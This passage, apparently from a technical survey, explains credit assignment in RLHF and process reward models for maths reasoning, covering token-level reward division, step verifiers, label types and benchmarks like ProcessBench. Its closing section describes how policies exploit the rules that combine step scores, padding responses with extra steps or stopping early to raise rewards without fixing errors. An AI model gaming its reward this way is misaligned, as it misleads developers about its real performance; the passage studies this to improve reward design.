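1. The base model writes four complete answers, and the reward model picks the best.
2. The system cuts this answer at a random point, keeps the opening and has the base model write a new ending.
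3. The reward model scores the new complete answer. If it scores higher, the system keeps it. If it scores lower by d, the system keeps it with probability exp(−3.5d), where d is measured in standard deviations of the first four scores.
4. The system repeats the cutting and rewriting 12 times.

An answer that scores half a standard deviation lower is therefore accepted about 17% of the time. The acceptance rule depends only on the rewards, because the base model generated both endings and its probabilities cancel. The procedure doesn't require defining a score for a prefix. With enough repetitions, it would sample from the ideal RLHF policy, though twelve repetitions only approximate this.

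The method raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, and from 69% to 79% on 500 maths problems. The main experiments compare it with ordinary decoding and with a search method that uses no reward model, so they don't show whether it beats best-of-N or a prefix-trained scorer with the same amount of compute. On open-ended tasks, it averaged 415 seconds per question, compared with 21 for ordinary decoding.

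## Can one score for a response be divided among its tokens or sentences?

RLHF training depends less on prefix scores than guided decoding does, because the policy finishes each response before the reward model scores it, and complete responses are what the reward model was trained on. But a 300-token response involves 300 choices, and the learning algorithm has to determine which of them to make more likely from a single score.

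### How PPO and GRPO spread the score

The standard method gives the whole score to the final token and zero to every other token, apart from the penalty for drifting from the original model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q* that this treats the response as one action when training the reward model but as many actions when training the policy.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, bridges the gap with a value function V, which it trains alongside the policy. The advantage of token t is

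A(t) = sum over k ≥ t of (γλ)^(k−t) · [reward(k) + γV(prefix after k) − V(prefix before k)].

If the predicted final reward rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the policy writes a token, that token immediately gets credit of about 0.5. PPO therefore already divides the score among tokens, using a value model V that learns from the policy's own prefixes. Early in training, however, V predicts badly, and the score reaches earlier tokens mainly through the factor (γλ)^(k−t). With the common setting γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets about 0.6% of the final signal.

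GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response i the same advantage:

A(i) = (score of i − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one response in four scores 1 and the other three score 0, every token in the successful response, including any mistakes, has an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the others has an advantage of −0.58.

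### Dividing the score by attention

A reward model based on a transformer computes its score from a weighted mixture of information about the tokens. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these attention weights to share out the score. They take the weights from the last layer, average them over its parallel attention heads and rescale them to sum to 1. If R is the score and α(t) the weight on token t,

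reward(t) = β · α(t) · R,

and the last token also receives (1 − β) · R. The total is always R.

Chan and colleagues offer a proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it is a case of potential-based shaping. But the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state. Their potential is the score of the finished response times the attention on the text so far, and neither is known until the response is complete.

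The difference can change which response PPO learns to write. Suppose a prefix has two possible last tokens. One completes a response worth 2 and receives 10% of the attention, and the other completes a response worth 1 and receives 50%. With β = 1, the last token's reward is 0.2 in the better response and 0.5 in the worse one, and the earlier tokens get the rest. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward, because a later choice normally can't change an earlier reward, so it would learn to write the worse response. With β = 0.5, the last token's reward is 1.1 in the better response and 0.75 in the worse one, so PPO would learn to write the better one.

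If the token rewards for each response add up to its original score, the ranking of complete responses stays the same. But token-by-token learning also requires each token's reward to stay fixed once the policy has generated that token.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. A false sentence in a good answer earns a positive reward, which is larger if the reward model attends to that sentence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses attention in simulated control tasks, but only as a guide for redistributing reward, on the grounds that importance is not the same as value.

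### Score differences at sentence boundaries

Another method scores the text after every sentence and rewards each sentence with the change:

reward(sentence i) = r(prompt, sentences 1 to i) − r(prompt, sentences 1 to i−1).

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle, and the reward model gives the bare prompt 0.4. The scores here are invented.

| Sentence | Score so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
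| Use white vinegar or citric acid. | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Here is what to do. | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Half-fill the kettle with the mixture, boil it, wait an hour and rinse. | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Total | | 2.0 |

The rewards add up to the final score minus the prompt's score. Because the prompt's score is the same for every response, the ranking of complete responses can't change. Each reward also depends only on the text so far, which makes this potential-based shaping.

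The second sentence still gets −1.2 for leaving the answer unfinished. Adding the later rewards corrects this, as it did for the robot in the corridor. The total is −1.2 + 2.1 = 0.9, which is the final score minus the score before that sentence.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) tests differences taken from an ordinary response-level reward model. The researchers trained one Llama 3.2 3B policy on these differences and another on rewards from a model designed to score sentences. DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, preferred the second policy to the first 76.5% of the time and to the starting model 79.1% of the time. These rates are close, so training on the ordinary model's differences seems to have achieved little. When the second policy was compared with one trained on the ordinary model's score for the whole response, the judge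 preferred the second policy only 58.5% of the time.

Using the differences between successive prefix scores as rewards made training much worse, even though the score itself was useful and the change should not have affected the optimal policy. A likely reason is that the prefix score serves as a baseline in the credit for every later choice, and noise in that baseline averages out only over many samples.

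The sentence-level model learns from ordinary preferences between responses. It gives each sentence a weight w(i) and fits

score(response) = sum of w(i) · reward(sentence i).

With equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel, leaving an ordinary reward model. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the kettle answer scores 0.91. Policy training sums the same weighted differences, so it maximises the quantity that was fitted to the preferences. But the weights depend on the whole response, so later text can change the reward of an earlier sentence, as with attention.

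Score differences work better as rewards when the evaluator can score partial text meaningfully. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Large to avoid toxic language, rewarding each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score from Perspective, a public classifier. The most toxic of four continuations scored 0.081 on average, compared with 0.130 when the policy received one score for the whole text and 0.192 before training. Toxicity also fell faster during training than it did with a single score.

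### Segments, and an average that becomes a sum

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score segments of up to about twenty tokens. Like CARDS, they start a new segment where the language model is uncertain about the next token. For a response of T segments, they fit the average to people's preferences:

score(response) = (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)) / T.

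PPO then maximises the sum of the segment rewards, and each segment's reward is split evenly among its tokens. The undetected constant from the robot clips returns here in a worse form. Adding 1 to every segment's reward raises both averages in a comparison by 1, even when the responses differ in length, so it doesn't affect any comparison's result. But it adds 1 to the sum for each segment, which can determine whether the policy writes long or short answers.

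Yin and colleagues rescale each reward by the typical mean and spread of rewards at its relative position in the response. This step affected the results more than the choice of unit. With Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.1% with this rescaling, 19.6% with no rescaling and 17.3% with one mean and spread for all segments. The starting model scored 18.9%, and ordinary PPO with a response-level reward model reached 27.1%.

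Smaller units did not always help. The win rate was 27.8% with token-level rewards and 25.6% with sentence-level rewards. When Yin and colleagues used the response-level reward model to score segments, the win rate fell to 14.4%, below the starting model's, and the average answer shrank from 1,473 characters to 691.

### Log-probability ratios as token rewards

TreeBoN scored prefixes by adding up log-probability ratios from a model trained by direct preference optimisation. Each ratio can also serve as the reward for its token:

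reward(t) = β · log[π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix)],

where π is the trained model and π_ref the model from which training started. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for an optimal π, this is the true reward plus the change in soft value, and hence an advantage.

In the two-token language from earlier, let the rewards be 3 for AA, 0 for AB, and 2 for both BA and BB. With β = 1, the ideal policy starts with A 58.8% of the time and follows it with another A 95.3% of the time, while the original model generates each token half the time. The two tokens of AA therefore score log(0.588/0.5) ≈ 0.16 and log(0.953/0.5) ≈ 0.64. Adding the two token scores in each response gives about 0.8 for AA, −2.2 for AB, and −0.2 for both BA and BB, which are the original rewards minus about 2.2.

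There is little evidence that real models divide credit this well. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The token rewards from a Pythia 2.8B model identified the two errors. Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applies the same ratio to reasoning. It fits the sum of the token rewards to whether the final answer is correct, through

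predicted probability of a correct answer = σ(sum of reward(t)),

and reads off the rewards of individual steps afterwards. Adding step labels from another dataset brought no further improvement. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps updating such a model during reinforcement learning, using only the correctness of the policy's latest answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the ratio to the actions of AI agents and learns from comparisons of whole runs, noting that PRIME requires outcomes that are simply right or wrong.

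Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that the division among the tokens remains ambiguous because training constrains only the total. This is compatible with the proof that an exact reward for all finished responses determines every token's probability, because a real dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt. The model can therefore move reward from one token of a response to another by adjusting the probabilities of alternatives that are not in the data.

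Their tests support the objection. They compared an implicit process reward model of this kind with one trained to predict the outcome from every prefix. With Qwen3-8B, the two were about equally good at choosing among complete solutions, with average accuracies of 46.7% and 46.8%. The implicit model was worse on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, with an F1 score of 42.2 against 45.6 for the other model. With Qwen3-0.6B, the scores were 25.4 and 39.1. Some of the difference may come from the format of the ProcessBench solutions, which neither model had seen in training.

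### When people label the parts

None of these methods uses human judgments about which parts of a response are good. Wu and colleagues collected such judgments for answers to factual questions. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The model for irrelevance and repetition gave +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the model for false or unverifiable statements gave +1 or −1 to each sentence, and the model for missing information scored the whole answer.

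These rewards are easy to interpret because a −1 for a sentence predicts that a person would mark an error there. But the relevance model was right only 69.6% of the time and the factual model 77.8%. In pairwise comparisons, the completeness model was right 70.9% of the time, against 57.2% for a reward model trained on overall preferences. Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one. Labelling errors and labelling overall preferences each took about six minutes per question.

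People preferred the answers of a T5-large model trained on these rewards 30.5% of the time, preferred those of one trained on overall preferences 24.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. The comparison changes the type of feedback and the number of reward models as well as the unit, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of smaller units. Labeling parts of a response also doesn't determine how to combine their rewards. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied from its source passages.

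### Better answers or faster training?

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to rewrite rejected responses as preferred ones. Each token of a new response earns +1 until the rewrite first differs from the response. After that, a token earns −1 if the reward model would have written a different one and 0 otherwise. These rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the ranking of responses, since a good answer in different words also loses points. However, the method allows a useful comparison between giving the token rewards one at a time and giving their sum at the end.

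The table compares final results with divided rewards to those with one score per response. The last three rows come from the tests by Gao and colleagues.

| Divided reward | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | OpenLLaMA 7B | Judge preferred it 69% of the time |
| Sentence-level model | Llama 3.2 3B | Judge preferred it 58.5% of the time, or 51.4% after correcting for length |
| Segment-level model | Llama 3 8B | Win rate rose from 21.2% to 25.1% |
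| Rewriting model, tokens instead of their sum | Gemma 2B | Safety win rate rose from 71% to 88% |
| Implicit rewards with GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | Maths accuracy fell from 14.5% to 13.3% |
| PRIME | Qwen3-8B | Maths accuracy rose from 33.5% to 34.4% |
| PRIME | Llama 3.2 3B | Maths accuracy fell from 9.8% to 9.2% |

Several of these comparisons also change the reward model. The attention and rewriting tests keep it fixed, and both favour dividing the score. A further test in the sentence-level paper does too. The judge preferred the policy trained on separate sentence rewards to one trained on their sum 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% after correcting for length.

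Better final results may still reflect faster learning, because these experiments stop after a limited amount of training. Chan and colleagues expected little difference in final performance, since the optimal policies should be the same. On film reviews written by GPT-2, their method matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half the steps and then exceeded it.

Much of the benefit may come from spreading the score across tokens, regardless of how it is divided. In the dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the score at the end, 6.44 with the score divided equally among the tokens, and 6.55 with attention weights. Equal division gives early tokens a signal before the value function has learned to provide one, though it adds no information about which tokens were good. It also kept training stable on long reviews, where ordinary RLHF often collapsed, but it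 did worse than ordinary RLHF on reviews of normal length (6.60 versus 7.21).

### Step rewards that GRPO already contains

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO implicitly gives credit to individual steps when responses share an opening. Adding up the updates for the shared tokens has the same effect as giving each of those tokens the average score of the responses that begin that way. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the opening's value. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally.

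In their example, six responses score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. These three average 0.33, below the average of 0.42 for all six, so GRPO makes the opening less likely even though it leads to the best response.

When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of six responses, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no such structure. The test is lenient, since a group passes if two of its responses agree for one token longer than the others. Once a response has diverged from all the others, each of its remaining tokens still gets the score of the whole response.

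Sullivan and Koller consider the treatment of the shared opening a flaw, because three responses lower its probability at once. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of responses that share it. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. With Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 8.4% to 10.0% in one setting and fell from 10.0% to 9.7% in the other. On average, the models reached their best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps.

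This is a flaw if the policy could soon learn to find the best ending, because GRPO then makes the opening rarer too early. If the policy keeps finishing the opening as it does now, making it rarer does raise the average reward. Dividing the updates helps in the first case, but it also gives common openings less weight than they have in the average reward that the policy is supposed to maximise.

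### Matching the unit of optimisation to the unit of reward

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team took the opposite approach in 2025 with GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation). They argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, so if the reward is given for a whole response, the algorithm should optimise whole responses.

The argument concerns a correction that GRPO makes when it reuses responses for several updates. The policy has changed since it wrote them, so GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits the effect of ratios far from 1. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response of T tokens:

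ratio = [π_new(response) / π_old(response)]^(1/T).

Suppose one token in a 100-token response becomes three times as likely and the others don't change. In GRPO, that token has a ratio of 3, and if the response scored well, the limit stops the token from being reinforced further. In GSPO, all 100 tokens have a ratio of about 1.01, and GSPO keeps or drops the whole response. Zheng and colleagues regard the token ratios as noise that builds up over long responses and can destabilise training. When each batch is used for only one update, every ratio is 1 and this difference between the algorithms disappears.

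## Do verifiers of reasoning measure whether a step is correct or whether the answer will be?

In mathematics, a computer can usually check the final answer but not the steps that lead to it, so labels for whole solutions are easy to get and labels for steps are hard to get. Developers train *verifiers*, reward models that judge reasoning, on both kinds of label and on several substitutes. All these verifiers score each step between 0 and 1, but the score can be either the chance that the step is correct or the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer.

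### Outcome verifiers read step by step

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier on the whole solution's label at every token. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on GSM8K, had them write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by its final answer. At test time, the verifier picked the best of 100 new solutions. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

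Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that made a single prediction at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-level verifier overtook it. They suspected that predicting at every token encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. But with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the single-prediction verifier did about as well, so much of the token-level verifier's advantage may have been protection against overfitting.

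In a few hand-picked examples, the token-level score fell right after an arithmetic mistake. One solution got a low score for faulty reasoning even though its answer was right, so its training label would have been "correct".

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared an outcome verifier's predictions with both human step labels and outcome labels. The verifier, built on a 70-billion-parameter model, predicted after each step whether the final answer would be right. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, the verifier's predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time.

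Sound early steps are often followed by a slip that nobody could have predicted, which could explain this result for those steps. But the result was similar at the last step, where there is nothing left to predict. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They warn against generalising, because in grade-school maths wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, so the two kinds of label mostly coincide.

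The outcome verifier also helped find sound solutions. With majority voting, 11.4% of the right answers came from solutions with at least one wrong step. Choosing among 96 solutions with the outcome verifier reduced this to 4.4%, and a verifier trained on human step labels reduced it to 3.5%. The difference between the two verifiers means little, because the 4.4% could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to see an error, and because the step-trained verifier started from the outcome verifier's parameters.

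### Step labels from people

Lightman and colleagues asked people to label each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and anything else is negative. Even these labels partly reflect whether a step will help reach the solution, since a correct step that makes no progress isn't labelled positive. Counting neutral steps as good brings the verifier closer to judging correctness alone.

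The labellers usually stopped at the first negative step. Later steps are hard to judge because their algebra may be valid but start from a wrong value of x. Stopping early also makes the comparison with outcome labels fairer. For a wrong solution, both kinds of label show that there is a mistake, and step labels also show where it is.

The resulting PRM, fine-tuned from GPT-4, solved 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems from MATH by choosing among up to 1,860 solutions to each. It beat both an outcome verifier and majority voting. Because the two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and provided both step and outcome labels for the same solutions. Training on step labels still gave clearly better results. Outcome labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels based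 on checking final answers, probably because the PRM could reject right answers that rested on bad reasoning.

### Step labels from completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labels with Monte Carlo labels. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimates this by having a language model, the *completer*, finish the solution from that step several times. A *soft* label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

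Consider two steps from different problems, each with eight completions:

| Step | Completions with the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but easy to recover from | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Correct, but with a hard problem still ahead | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft labels rank the wrong step above the correct one, and the hard labels treat both as good. Requiring two successes would make the hard labels worse, because the wrong step would pass and the correct one would fail. The labels accurately measure the completer's chances of reaching the right answer, but those chances do not show which step is correct. A completer can get from a wrong step to the right answer by fixing the error, making a second error that cancels it, or reproducing an answer memorized in training.

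Sampling more completions does not solve the problem. If the true chance of reaching the right answer is 3/8 from the wrong step and 1/8 from the correct one, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 about 85% of the time with four completions and 98% with eight. The correct step gets that label 41% of the time with four and 66% with eight. Extra completions therefore raise the share of difficult but correct steps labelled 1, but also the share of wrong steps. When Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, the hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels with more completions, but verifiers trained on them were no better.

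The labels also become dated as completers improve. Suppose a stronger completer succeeds 7 times in 8 after the correct step and 6 times in 8 after the wrong one. The soft labels rise to 0.875 and 0.75, although neither step has changed. A verifier trained on the old labels would steer the stronger model away from a difficult approach that it could now complete. A completer that recovered from every mistake would give every step a label of 1, so its labels could not distinguish wrong steps from correct ones.

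Labels of this kind can still help choose among finished solutions. With 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B, Wang, Li and colleagues' verifier reached 47.0% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome verifier and 45.4% for majority voting.

Comparing the completer's chances of success before and after a step partly separates the step's correctness from the problem's difficulty. If the completer already had a 1-in-8 chance on the hard problem, the correct step leaves that chance unchanged, whereas the wrong step may have cut a chance of 6 in 8 to 3 in 8. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps by this change when training models to write software tests. Human reviewers changed 46 of 450 step labels, or about 10%. The labels still depend on the completer, since a model that easily repairs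 a mistake will show little drop after it.

Formal checkers do not need a completer. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3, an automatic logic solver, to test whether each step of a logic problem follows from its premises, and uses the proof assistant Isabelle for arithmetic word problems. The Z3 labels do not depend on what comes after the step, but this approach requires translating the reasoning into formal logic.

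### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step verification directly. Each of its 3,400 cases is a maths problem with a written solution, and the verifier must name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. The solutions come from twelve Qwen and Llama models. Up to five experts labelled each solution, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% on which no three experts agreed, so the remaining cases may be clearer than typical ones.

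The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 · E · C / (E + C),

where E is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error, and C is the share of correct solutions that it clears. A verifier that calls everything correct has C = 100% and E = 0, so its F1 is 0. With E = 30% and C = 90%, F1 is 45%.

The expert labels also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the last two being sets of Olympiad-level problems. A right answer is therefore weaker evidence of correct steps on harder problems, which makes labels that count a step as good because it led to a right answer less reliable. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels scored 31.5 on average, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5.

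### Three kinds of label compared

These two PRMs differed in more than their labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared labels more closely by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model on each of three kinds. The Monte Carlo labels and those from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, covered the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels again came from Lightman and colleagues. The last two columns are for Omni-MATH.

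| Labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | First errors found | Correct solutions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12% | 54% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22% | 95% |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 30% | 86% |

Training on human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data, even though the labels covered only MATH problems. The Monte Carlo verifier found few errors on Omni-MATH and rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. One would expect this if its labels penalised correct steps whenever the rest of the problem was hard. On GSM8K, where completers usually succeed, the Monte Carlo verifier had the highest F1 of the three, at 74.0.

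Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, but the resulting verifier matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after this filtering. For hard labels, the best rule was to label a step incorrect only if all eight completions failed.

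### Why best-of-N can favour the wrong verifier

The two tests in the table rank the three kinds of label in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small, and none of the three verifiers beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. But best-of-N is also biased, because it checks only the final answer of the chosen solution.

Suppose one solution reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel, and another is sound until a slip in its last line makes the answer wrong. A verifier that predicts whether the final answer will be correct picks the first, which best-of-N evaluation marks as correct. A verifier that scores the correctness of each step and multiplies the scores may pick the second, because it has one bad step instead of two, and that choice is marked wrong. Developers who choose their PRM by best-of-N results will therefore tend to select one that predicts final answers.

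Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in published PRMs. In four of them, the final step received the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. They interpret this as a drift from judging the process to judging the outcome. Some of it might be normal for verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, since a failing solution's chance of success is often lowest only once the wrong answer appears.

A more direct test uses the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 14% of these on average, and every PRM from other developers did so in less than 30%. Zhang and colleagues' PRMs, trained on the filtered labels, reached 54% with 7 billion parameters and 58% with 72 billion.

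Their 72-billion-parameter models also show that best-of-N performance is a poor measure of how well a model judges individual steps. An outcome reward model and the PRM were almost equally good at choosing among eight solutions, at 68.9% and 69.3%. When both scored solutions step by step on ProcessBench, the outcome model's F1 was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the type of label. For verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, Zhang and colleagues got the best best-of-N results by using only the last step's score. Each score is a forecast of the final result, so multiplying them counts the same forecast repeatedly. For verifiers trained on human or model-judge labels, the product or minimum of the step scores worked better.

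### Steps cut in different places

Verifying steps also requires deciding where each one ends. The ProcessBench solutions had very uneven paragraphs, some too short to contain a complete thought and others containing several, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the breaks before the experts labelled anything. In everyday use, a PRM scores solutions whose breaks have not been redrawn this way.

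*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ends steps at the 2% of tokens where the language model's confidence in its next token was lowest. Only 2.7% of these low-confidence tokens were line breaks. Mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of all tokens but contained 21% of the low-confidence ones. A PRM that scores only at line breaks therefore misses most of the low-confidence tokens.

Scoring at positions that process reward models (PRMs) weren't trained on did little harm when the task was to choose the best of 64 finished solutions. When Liu, Lu and colleagues read scores at five random positions, two PRMs trained on line breaks lost 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points. Of two AdaptiveStep PRMs, one lost 0.2 points and the other gained 1.1. But this best-of-N task is a poor test of how well a PRM judges steps, so these results don't show that the individual scores stayed accurate.

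The mismatch mattered more when the PRMs chose single tokens during generation. On GSM8K, Math-Shepherd's PRM lowered a Mistral model's accuracy from 77.1% to 75.7%, while an AdaptiveStep PRM built on the same base model raised it to 77.3%. On the harder MATH problems, both PRMs improved accuracy, but Math-Shepherd's did slightly better (27.6% against 26.8%), so dividing solutions into finer steps did not reliably help.

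Splitting reasoning wherever the model is unsure can also produce fragments. *Believe Your Model* (2026), which checks a model's confidence during reasoning, found that splitting only at high-entropy tokens made the steps far too short. Its experiments with such splits needed a minimum step length of 200, and the method itself splits at paragraph breaks.

### Scores that agree with the next score

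A verifier may give three routine lines of algebra scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. A search that drops low-scoring drafts could then abandon a sound solution at the second line. *TDRM* (2025) reduces such jumps with temporal-difference learning, which trains each score towards the score of the following step. The quantity to shrink is the temporal-difference error,

δ = reward + γ · V(next step) − V(current step),

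where V is the verifier's score. Compared with an ordinary PRM, TDRM's errors had a lower average and varied less.

Value functions should have this kind of consistency. If a score is the chance of eventual success, the average score after the next step should equal the current score. A correctness score has no such constraint and should fall sharply at the first error. Even a perfect value function should fall when the policy makes a mistake from which it rarely recovers. A verifier can also easily be smooth without being accurate, since one that gave every step 0.5 would have no jumps.

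### Reasoning that corrects itself

Most of these verifiers were trained on tidy solutions, in which an error usually invalidates the steps after it. Reasoning models write long traces in which they try ideas, notice mistakes and start again. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) found that PRMs trained mainly on final responses were unreliable on such traces. It trains its own PRM on traces paired with the responses they led to, using one signal for each step and another for the whole trace.

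Self-correction also makes the two meanings of a step score harder to reconcile. Suppose a trace contains "7 × 8 = 54", then "no, 56", and continues correctly. Under the first-error convention, the trace fails at its first line. A verifier that judges each line separately should mark the first line wrong and the second right, so the minimum score is still low. A value function may give every line a high score, because the model usually catches such slips. A low score is useful to someone checking the trace as an argument, but it would mislead a system deciding whether to let the model continue.

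*GPRM* (2026) evaluates each step using the steps that follow it. It checks whether later steps use the step reasonably, whether the step still helps solve the problem, and whether it is valid in itself. It then adds its judgment to the history it uses to evaluate the next step. This could distinguish an error that is later abandoned from one that the answer depends on. But GPRM cannot score a partial solution directly. A search that uses it must first complete the solution from each candidate step, so the score again depends on the model that writes the rest of the solution.

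### How accurate are step verifiers in 2026?

In a September 2026 comparison on ProcessBench, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from Zhang and colleagues (2025), still had the best overall result. The paper's own method did better on the MATH portion, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model finds the exact first error in 65% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and judges 79% of correct ones to be error-free.

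A general reasoning model can be more accurate than a specialised verifier. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024 with only a prompt to check the solution paragraph by paragraph, compared with 78.3 for the best Qwen PRM. o1-mini can reason at length before judging a solution, whereas a standard PRM scores each step directly, which takes much less compute when a search has thousands of steps to check.

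Much of the recent progress is in making labels easier to produce. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM without any step labels and beat a prompted model judge by 8 to 14 F1 points, depending on the problem set. Finding errors remained harder than recognising correct solutions. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) used labels that favour steps moving the model towards the known answer, and got better results on ProcessBench than with Monte Carlo labels. These labels still measure progress towards the answer, although ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct.

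Outside mathematics, it is less clear what a correct step is. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search for documents before answering, using labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. When a stronger model audited these labels, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information.

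## How do policies exploit the way step scores are combined?

A verifier that scores every step correctly can still give a bad training signal, because reinforcement learning has to combine the step scores and the policy controls the number of steps. Suppose a solution's third step is wrong and its four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The policy can raise the combined score without fixing the mistake, either by splitting each good step into three that also score 0.9 or by stopping after the first step.

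| What the policy writes | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four steps | 2.9 | 0.725 | 0.2 |
| Each good step split into three | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| The first step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A policy can raise the sum of the step scores by writing more steps. It can raise the mean by padding, but stopping before the mistake raises it more. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum, though stopping early can. The product of the scores, another common choice, falls from 0.15 to 0.08 when the good steps are split, so a policy can raise it by merging steps, as well as by stopping early.

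These gains would remain even if every step score were correct, so they come from the combination rule. Other exploits work only because the verifier scores something incorrectly, and changing the rule would not stop them.

### Padding the sum

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train small Qwen models on maths problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a PRM added between 0 and 1 point for every step. Six needless steps scoring 0.9 each would therefore earn 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

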